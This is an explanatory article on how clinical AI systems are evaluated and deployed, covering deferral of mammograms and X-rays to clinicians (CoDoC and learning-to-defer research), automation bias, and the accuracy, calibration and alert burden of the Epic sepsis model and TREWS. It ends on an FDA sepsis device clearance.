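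At least one radiologist will read every image in EDITH, so the trial won't test whether AI alone can safely clear women. The National Health Service will change its procedure only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as current practice, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Testing whether it is as safe requires a margin, and a trial of this size could use a stricter one than MASAI did. If half of the women form a comparison group and interval cancers are about as common as in Sweden, EDITH could rule out an increase of about 12% in their rate when the true rates are equal.

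## Learning when the clinician would do better

The breast-screening studies used the AI's risk score or its uncertainty to decide which mammograms to pass to radiologists. Both measures describe only the AI, so a rule built on them can send a case to someone who is even more likely to get it wrong. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give the example of a system that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The system is unreliable on melanomas without pigment, so a rule to defer when unsure would pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the system's uncertain answer.

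Suppose the system is 70% likely to be right about one patient and 92% likely to be right about another. The doctor is right on 60% of cases like the first and 98% of cases like the second. Ignoring the cost of the doctor's time, the system should decide the first case and defer the second. No confidence threshold can produce that result, and neither can Chow's rule if it uses a single human error rate for all cases.

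### How CoDoC chooses what to defer

Google researchers built CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) to make this comparison in medical imaging. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describe it in a preprint of an article that *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. Hospitals usually can't modify a diagnostic AI, because regulators require it to stay in a fixed form. CoDoC is therefore a separate small model that learns from three facts about each past case:

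1. the AI's score, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease);
2. the clinician's decision;
3. the true outcome, for example from a biopsy.

It never uses the image. For each score, CoDoC estimates whether patients would do better if the AI decided or if the clinician did. Only cases where the two disagree matter. Take an invented set of 200 women with cancer and 10,000 without, and an AI that recalls every woman with a score above 0.4:

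| AI score | Women with cancer | Of these, cleared by the clinician | Healthy women | Of these, cleared by the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 400 | 360 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 25 | 20 | 10 |

Deferring the women in the first row would miss 3 cancers but avoid 360 false alarms, lowering sensitivity by 1.5 percentage points and raising specificity by 3.6. Deferring those in the second row would lower sensitivity by 12.5 points and raise specificity by only 0.1. If both measures count equally, CoDoC defers the first group and leaves the second to the AI.

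If the hospital instead put 80% of the weight on sensitivity, the loss in the first row would be 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and the gain 0.2 × 3.6 = 0.72, so the AI would decide those cases too. Deferral has the opposite effect below the AI's cut-off, where it finds some cancers that the AI would have cleared but adds some false alarms.

Real data sets often contain too few cancers to fill such a table reliably. Many thresholds may then fit the past cases equally well, and some will work badly on new patients. CoDoC smooths the counts across neighbouring scores, which leaves a single best range of scores to defer, usually in the middle of the scale. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing did better than a direct search for thresholds on small data sets but made almost no difference on large ones.

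### What the simulations found

The main test used past mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. CoDoC either accepted the AI's result or used the decision that the readers had recorded at the time. These are the results for the versions that aimed to reduce false alarms:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
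|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

Dvijotham and colleagues summarise the third row as 25% fewer false positives than two readers, with no loss of detection and 66% less work for clinicians. The preprint's table implies a somewhat smaller reduction in false positives, from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, or about a fifth.

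They also write that deferring to one reader was more accurate than double reading and required only 15% of a single reader's workload. This claim is doubtful because sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, which means about 13 more missed cancers among the 414 women with cancer. In their statistical tests, they counted a result as "non-inferior" if it was less than 5 points worse, which would allow about 20 more missed cancers in this group than with double reading.

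The second task was tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where clinics use chest X-rays to decide who needs a genetic test of their sputum. Dvijotham and colleagues had data on 23,954 people, readings by radiologists, and scores from five commercial AI systems. For three of the systems, CoDoC cut false positives by 5% to 15% compared with the AI alone, while keeping sensitivity about the same. A radiologist read roughly one X-ray in three or four.

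CoDoC gave no significant improvement for the other two systems. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers used the test cases themselves to choose up to ten separate score ranges for CoDoC, an advantage it would not have in real use. Even then, it barely beat the AI alone. These two systems were much more accurate than the radiologists, and their scores could not be used to identify the cases where a radiologist would have done better. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral service.

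CoDoC also improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader in England whose decisions it had not learned from. The mammography AI was less accurate on an American population it had not been trained on, but after relearning its ranges from local cases, CoDoC still did better than either the AI or the radiologists.

All of these results come from simulations on old records. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) calls the work "purely theoretical" and reports that the researchers were evaluating it with outside partners. No prospective trial of CoDoC appears to have been published since. As with the earlier breast-screening simulations, only a trial can show how clinicians would decide once they read mostly difficult cases and know that the AI deferred those cases to them.

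### The learning-to-defer objective

CoDoC treats two patients with the same score alike, even if one has a kind of tumour that clinicians recognise easily. A broader family of methods, called learning to defer, uses the case itself to predict who will be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the aim as minimising the errors of the whole team:

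$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[r(X)=0]\,\mathbb{1}[h(X)\neq Y] + \mathbb{1}[r(X)=1]\,\mathbb{1}[M\neq Y]\big]$$

Here *X* is the case, *Y* the truth, *h*(*X*) the classifier's answer and *M* the person's answer. The deferral rule *r* is 0 if the classifier decides and 1 if the person does, and each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A case therefore counts as an error only if the classifier or person deciding it gets it wrong. The best rule defers whenever the person is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on that case. Madras and colleagues show that if the person's expected loss is the same on every case, the deferral problem reduces to the older problem of deciding when to abstain.

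Training needs a different formula, because a small change to a network usually leaves its number of errors unchanged, so the error count doesn't show how to adjust the network. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. Their formula rewards the network for raising the probability of the true answer on every training case, and also for raising the probability of "defer" on cases the person got right.

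They prove that this leads to the correct rule, given enough data and a flexible enough network. For the first patient above, the classifier is 70% likely to be right and the doctor 60%. The ideal network divides both numbers by 1 + 0.6, which gives the diagnosis a probability of 44% and "defer" 37.5%. The diagnosis has the higher probability, so the classifier decides.

A simpler approach is to train the classifier and a model of the person separately, then compare them. Mozannar and Sontag use an invented population of two groups to show how this can fail. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, and the classifier is too simple to fit both groups. If the classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to everyone and does badly on both groups. Training it together with the deferral rule means it can fit the smaller group well, deferring the larger group to the expert.

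A classifier trained this way may be poor on cases it was never meant to decide, so its accuracy on all cases is a poor guide to how accurate the classifier and expert are together. It also can't safely take over when the expert is ill or busy. A clinic that wants a fallback for those times needs to specify and test one separately.

### Few labels, changing staff and limited time

Learning to defer requires examples of what people decided, and the standard methods need every expert to label every training case. This is slow and expensive when the experts are radiologists. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, instead estimate an expert's missing labels during training. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a method that chooses which expert to ask about each training case, and reports accuracy comparable to full labelling with at most one query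 per case.

Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, train a deferral rule with as few as 20 labelled examples per expert. Their system summarises those examples, predicts which of the remaining images the expert would label correctly, and trains the rule on those predictions. They report that its performance quickly approaches that of a system trained on complete labels.

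But their experts are computer programs. In the ten-class tests, each program labels eight kinds of image perfectly and always gets the other two wrong, a pattern that is easy to detect from two examples of each kind. It would be much harder to detect that a radiologist misses 12% of faint tumours. In 20 cases with such tumours, the radiologist would miss between two and three on average, and would miss none about 8% of the time.

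Staff changes are also a problem, because early systems had to be retrained whenever the expert changed. *Learning to Defer to a Population* introduced a deferral rule that adapts to a new expert from a small set of their past decisions. Ramgolam and colleagues build on this work.

The same clinician's performance also changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They trained a deferral rule that considers a case's position in the session and whether the expert's recent decisions were right. On chest X-rays, the model and expert together had an average AUROC of 0.836 with this rule and 0.792 with a rule that ignored time. However, the radiologist was simulated, and the researchers had exaggerated the decline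 in the radiologist's performance to make the methods easier to tell apart.

They also replayed three people's real answers from labelling everyday photographs. The team's accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In simulations based on the same three people, hiding the expert's recent results from the system lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from knowing how an expert's accuracy usually changes during a session. This helps in screening, where nobody may know for months whether a radiologist was right. A clinic might get much of the gain from a rule that defers fewer cases late in a shift, or from giving its radiologists a break.

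A third difficulty is that people have limited time. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a system without workload limits tends to send every case to the best expert, so they add a constraint on how the work is shared. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) also assigns cases within a limit for each expert.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study what happens when deferred cases wait in a queue. Their setting is a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts, but the argument applies to other systems. Adding a case to the queue costs the expert's time and also delays later cases. The system should defer when

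$$c_e(1-h) > M(b),$$

where *h* is the model's accuracy at its current level of confidence and *c*ₑ the cost of an error. *M*(*b*) is the full cost of adding one more case when *b* are already waiting. With an error cost of 100 and a review cost of 5, the threshold is 95% accuracy when nobody has to wait, as in the example of Chow's rule. If the queue is long enough for one more case to cause 15 in extra delays, *M* is 20 and the threshold falls to 80%.

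Saketos and colleagues also deal with missing feedback. The system learns whether its answer was right only if an expert reviews it. Suppose answers at some confidence level are right 80% of the time, but the first five that experts review are all right, which would happen about a third of the time. A system that estimated its accuracy from those five reviews alone would stop deferring such answers, and would then get no more feedback to correct the estimate.

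Their algorithm therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy. If it expects 50,000 questions in total, five right answers out of five give an estimate of only 7%. Reaching 95% would take about 260 right answers in a row. In tests on mathematics and medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference when experts were slow.

The model assumes that experts are always right, which makes deferral look better than it is. It also has the AI decide every new case when the queue is full. That may be acceptable for customer service, but on a clinic's busiest days the AI would decide the cases it is least fit to decide. A medical specification should state whether such cases wait, go to another clinic, or lead the clinic to stop accepting patients.

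Researchers have mostly solved these problems one at a time. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) explicitly excludes missing labels, changes in expert behaviour and limits on availability from its analysis. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets the available experts change from case to case, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how experts' accuracy falls as they tire. A hospital faces all these problems at once, and simulated experts can't show how well the solutions work together.

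### Which cases people receive

An average deferral rate can hide large differences between groups of patients. CoDoC was not given patients' ages, but it deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI had much lower specificity than the reader. Deferral recovered much of the lost accuracy but still did not beat the reader alone. If deferred patients had to wait longer for a result, older women would wait longer on average.

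More deferral isn't always better for a group, either. Madras and colleagues note that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some patients, a less biased system should defer to the doctor less often for those patients. A specification therefore needs figures for each group, as in eye screening, and here they should include the accuracy of the final decisions.

The difference can be extreme for types of disease. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained three kinds of neural network to outline liver tumours on CT scans from 103 patients. They then tested the networks on scans from other hospitals and simulated deferring the scans with the lowest confidence. For the best network on the larger test set of 118 patients, deferring 30% gave these results:

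| | Deferred scans | Scans the network kept |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 35 | 83 |
| Median tumour volume | 1.9 mL | 27 mL |
| Share with less than 5 mL of tumour | 66% | 17% |

The network had failed almost completely on the deferred scans, finding no tumour at all in 22 of them. Deferral cut the share of complete failures among the scans left to the network from 28.8% to 7.2%. The failures were largely due to the training data, where the median tumour volume was 108.5 mL and only 1.9% of patients had less than 5 mL of tumour, compared with 31.4% in the larger test set.

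Deferring the small tumours is better than missing them, but it limits the system's usefulness. Radiologists would still have to find most of the small tumours themselves, and the network would mainly save them the work of outlining large ones. Requiring a minimum coverage for each range of tumour sizes would reveal this limitation, which an acceptance criterion for average accuracy after deferral would miss.

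Deferral looks easier in this study than it would be in a clinic because every patient had at least one tumour and Kutlu and colleagues deferred scans with empty results first. Those results were always mistakes. In a clinic, many people have no liver tumour, so deferring every empty result would also send all the correctly cleared scans to a radiologist.

Deferring whole scans also doesn't help when the network misses a small tumour beside a large one. The 118 patients had 908 tumours, and 62% of these were smaller than 1 mL. The best network detected only 3% of those small tumours. A scan can therefore receive high confidence because of one large tumour even though the network has missed several small ones.

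Kutlu and colleagues also chose a confidence threshold on 15 patients from one source and applied it unchanged to the 118. Two of the networks kept 8 to 13 percentage points more scans than intended. The third should have kept 70% but kept only 40.7%, so radiologists would have received about twice as many scans as planned. A hospital should measure the deferral rate on its own patients before deciding how many radiologists it needs.

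### How people decide deferred cases

Kutlu and colleagues assume that expert review works, and other recent studies make similar assumptions. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (Yu, Collaco and colleagues, 2026), a Mayo Clinic team tested deferral rules on the records of thousands of intensive-care patients, assuming that reviewers would correct between 50% and 100% of the errors in deferred predictions. Only an experiment with real reviewers could narrow that range.

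Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they see. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) asked people to classify wildlife-camera photographs with help from an AI that deferred some of the photographs to them. The researchers varied whether participants learned that the AI had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. Telling people about the deferral while hiding the prediction significantly improved their accuracy. This may be because people look harder at a photograph they know is difficult, and because an unreliable prediction could mislead them.

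Radiologists are vulnerable to misleading predictions too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The table shows how often radiologists chose the right category:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
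|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Experience reduced it but did not remove it. The experiment did not involve deferral, and about a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, a higher error rate than a good screening system would have. But a system is most often wrong on the cases it defers, so the result is a strong reason to withhold its answer on those cases, at least until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. CoDoC does this by sending deferred images through the normal clinical procedure without AI.

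The broadest evidence on combining people with AI comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

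Combinations of people and AI tended to gain when the people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to ignore the AI's advice. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, which include diagnosis.

In more than 95% of the combinations in the meta-analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. In a deferral system, the AI decides some cases alone, so people can't overrule it on those cases when it is right. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence against showing people AI advice on every case than against dividing the cases between people and the AI. It still undermines the assumption that adding a person always makes a decision safer.

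A specification can include a test of that assumption. Before launch, testers can give the deferred cases to the clinicians who will handle them, with the screens and time limits they will have in practice, and compare their decisions with the AI's own answers. If the clinicians are no more accurate than the AI on those cases, deferring them adds work and delay without preventing errors.

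## Sepsis warnings and the need for true probabilities

A deferral system handles some cases without a clinician, but a warning system adds work because a nurse or doctor is expected to stop and examine a patient after each alert. The specification for a warning system therefore has to cover how many alerts staff can respond to and how early the alerts must come, as well as how accurate they must be.

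In sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. Many hospitals therefore use software that monitors every patient's record and warns staff when the risk seems high.

The Epic Sepsis Model is one of the most widely used programs. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals, released the first version in 2018. It gave each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and Epic recommended setting the threshold for alerting staff between 5 and 8. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

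### The Michigan validation

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on past records from their own hospital. It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the results were:

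| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.63 (Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83) |
| Sensitivity | 33% |
| Share of alerted patients who had sepsis | 12% |
| Share of all patients alerted | 18% |
| Patients flagged whom clinicians might otherwise have missed | 183, about 7% of those with sepsis |

The model alerted staff to about 6,900 hospitalisations, or roughly 38 for each of those 183 patients.

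The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap between the AUROC figures. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when.

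Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and discarded more and more of the late scores:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Alerted patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
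| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, an alerted patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient, so the alert gave clinicians no information. Some of the decline may have other causes, since the early scores use less data, and a doctor who orders a blood test has not necessarily recognised sepsis. But the model would have passed or failed a requirement for "an AUROC of at least 0.8" depending on which scores the tester counted.

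### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings, arguing in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that should come before real use. The company said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It also said the model would probably have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Epic further objected that the researchers defined sepsis differently and did not acknowledge two published studies of the model, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

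The point about the threshold is weak. The threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan's hospital used it for its real alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would have missed more. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds.

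The objection about definitions is stronger. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, agreed that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently. A hospital could have settled this before buying the model by stating which definition it cared about. If the model needs local tuning to work, the specification should also require that tuning and name who will do it.

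### Alert burden

The number of alerts can also change quickly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients the model flagged each day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained.

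The remaining patients were sicker on average because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but the study did not measure accuracy. Even correct alerts are of little use if nobody has time to respond. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

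### A threshold applied to doubled risks

Suppose a hospital wants staff to examine every patient whose risk of sepsis is at least 20%. By choosing this threshold, it accepts up to four unnecessary examinations for each patient with sepsis. Here are 1,000 invented patients, with one model that states their true risks and another that doubles them:

| Patients | Develop sepsis | Calibrated model states | Doubling model states |
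|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 40% | 80% |
| 200 | 24 | 12% | 24% |
| 750 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Both models rank the patients in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.86. But the calibrated model alerts staff to 50 patients, 20 of whom develop sepsis, while the doubling model alerts them to 250, 44 of whom do. The doubling model finds 24 more cases but raises 176 more false alarms, which is more than seven for each extra case, and the hospital was willing to accept only four.

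Net benefit puts this trade-off into one number. It counts the true alerts and subtracts the false ones, weighted by the harm that the threshold implies:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

*TP* is the number of true alerts, *FP* the number of false alerts, *N* the number of patients and *p*ₜ the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, each false alert has a weight of 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, so four false alerts cancel out one true alert.

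- **Calibrated model:** 20/1,000 − 30/1,000 × 0.25 = 0.0125
- **Doubling model:** 44/1,000 − 206/1,000 × 0.25 = −0.0075

The calibrated model has the same net benefit as finding 12.5 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The doubling model is worse than using no model, which has a net benefit of zero.

Hospitals differ in how many false alarms they will accept, so analysts calculate net benefit at a range of thresholds and plot the results. This is decision-curve analysis. The plot also includes lines for alerting staff to everyone and to no one, since a model is only useful where it beats both. For the invented patients, net benefit per 1,000 is:

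| Threshold | Calibrated model | Doubling model | Alert to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33.2 | 33.2 | 0 |
| 10% | 21.1 | 21.1 | −55.6 |
| 20% | 12.5 | −7.5 | −187.5 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 7.1 | −357.1 |
| 50% | 0 | −10.0 | −900.0 |

The doubling does harm only when the threshold is 20% or 50%, because it then pushes a group of patients over the threshold. A hospital that knew about the doubling could set the threshold at 40% and get the right alerts. In practice the error is rarely so uniform, and a doctor who sees "24%" has no reason to read it as 12%.

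It follows from the formula that net benefit is above zero only if the share of alerts that are correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV) is higher than the threshold. With a PPV of 12%, the original Epic model was worth having in Michigan only for a hospital that would accept more than seven false alarms for each sepsis case it caught. Even this calculation overstates the model's benefit, because it counts every true alert as useful, and only about a fifth of the patients the model correctly flagged were among the 183 whom clinicians might have missed.

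### The revised model

Epic began developing a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version, released in 2022, uses a set of decision trees instead of a regression formula, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Epic also replaced its billing-based definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international standard that requires signs of both infection and organ dysfunction.

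Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it to their own patients. It outperformed the original at every site. The original's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and the new model's from 0.82 to 0.92. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of cases:

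| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer there. If hospitals were willing to accept four false alarms per case, the alerts would help in Oregon and at Emory and make little net difference at MetroHealth, but Michigan would do better without them.

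The last row of the table shows a further limit. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before that hour ended and had no blood count. If they had counted these patients as missed, sensitivity would have been 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory instead of 60%. A sensitivity requirement has to cover patients for whom the system has no usable answer, as with the eye-screening system's refusals.

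These PPVs also count each patient once, whereas staff receive every alert. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new model, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. Using each patient's highest score, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alarms per true one. When they checked at every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms per true one. The first method gives better results partly because most patients without sepsis go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm.

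Many hospitals reduce the burden by silencing further alerts for a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation an eight-hour silence substantially cut the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, because early false alarms had suppressed later correct ones. Their result may overstate the harm, since a nurse who examined a patient after the first alert may still be watching closely hours later. Even so, a hospital should test the model together with its silencing rule.

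By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### How calibration is lost

Local training does not guarantee true probabilities. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the new model on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern US. They then ran it silently on 198,494 later encounters. They warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. At most half of the patients with the highest scores had sepsis, and decision curves showed a benefit only at low thresholds.

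Their expected calibration error was 0.05. A program that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had a lower error, 0.029, because only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis.

A model that starts out well calibrated can lose its calibration when sepsis becomes more or less common. Suppose a model is correct at a hospital where 7.1% of patients have sepsis, as in Oregon, and then moves to one where 2.2% do, as at MetroHealth. If patients with and without sepsis otherwise look the same at both, everyone's odds of sepsis shrink by the same factor:

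$$\frac{0.022/0.978}{0.071/0.929} \approx 0.29$$

A stated risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The true odds at the second hospital are 0.25 × 0.29 ≈ 0.07, which is a risk of about 7%. The ranking of patients stays the same.

Differences between hospitals also affect the ranking. The original Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very sick.

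Changes in medical practice have a similar effect. If a model treats an antibiotic order as a sign of sepsis and doctors start to prescribe antibiotics more freely, the same order implies a lower risk. The model's own alerts can also change practice. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as infected only if clinicians order cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help make the model's prediction look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced.

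The model's predictions also depend on how staff record data. At Mass General Brigham, the model treated patients with no oxygen entry as breathing ordinary air. If a ward started recording oxygen less carefully, the model would rate some of the ward's sickest patients as healthier than they were.

The choice of definition changes the results even when the patients and scores stay the same. Dutta and colleagues compared three definitions, using a cut-off that balanced sensitivity and specificity:

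| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the AUROC of 0.94 to a hospital that cares about Sepsis-3. A specification therefore has to name the definition, and the other details that changed the results at these hospitals. An invented one might require the following:

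- **Site and patients:** adults in the emergency department of one named hospital, including those without a blood count.
- **Outcome:** sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition.
- **Lead time:** for at least half of the patients with sepsis, an alert at least an hour before a clinician orders cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics.
- **Alert burden:** at least one alert in five is correct, counting every alert, and no nurse receives more than two per shift.
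- **Calibration:** of patients given a risk near 20%, between 15% and 25% develop sepsis.
- **Recalibration:** the hospital checks calibration every three months, and immediately if daily alerts rise or fall by a third.

The last entry needs a trigger for checks as well as a schedule. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline in ranking over almost six months, but in 2020 the share of patients with alerts more than doubled within weeks, so a quarterly check alone could have come too late.

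Some of these requirements may turn out to be incompatible. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department that set targets of 80% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of about 7.2%. Staff had stopped engaging with an earlier process that raised too many false alarms, so the team chose a cut-off that would avoid alert fatigue. The false-positive rate was lower than the target, but sensitivity was only 76%. Because the team had written down both targets, it could see how much sensitivity it had given up to reduce alerts.

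### TREWS and the evidence on survival

None of the validations above tested whether alerts help patients survive. The best-known attempt to find out is a study of TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes how Roy Adams and colleagues evaluated the system prospectively in five hospitals over two years.

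TREWS monitored 590,736 patients. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how sick they were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

The study compared fast and slow responses to an alert, not hospitals with and without TREWS. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* points out that clinicians' responses were not randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* suggests that alerts may have waited longer where the care team was small or overwhelmed, conditions that could have harmed patients with or without TREWS. The analysis also leaves out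 patients whom TREWS missed and the time staff spent on false alarms.

Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of the original Epic model, in which the odds of death from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the model's alerts. They doubt the finding because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and because more attention to sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases. This kind of study favoured a model that ranked patients poorly in Michigan, so observational results for TREWS also deserve some caution. They are still better evidence than an AUROC, because they concern what happened to patients after clinicians responded.

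*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of TREWS's better record to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it. This is plausible, but the two systems also differ in their data, definition of sepsis and hospital support, and no study has separated these causes.

### An acceptance criterion that a device missed

In April 2026, the FDA cleared a sepsis warning device from Bayesian Health, which Medical Device Network describes as part of the TREWS platform. The device displays the words "Sepsis Risk High" and is intended for all adults in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The company's acceptance criterion, set before the main study, was that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity.

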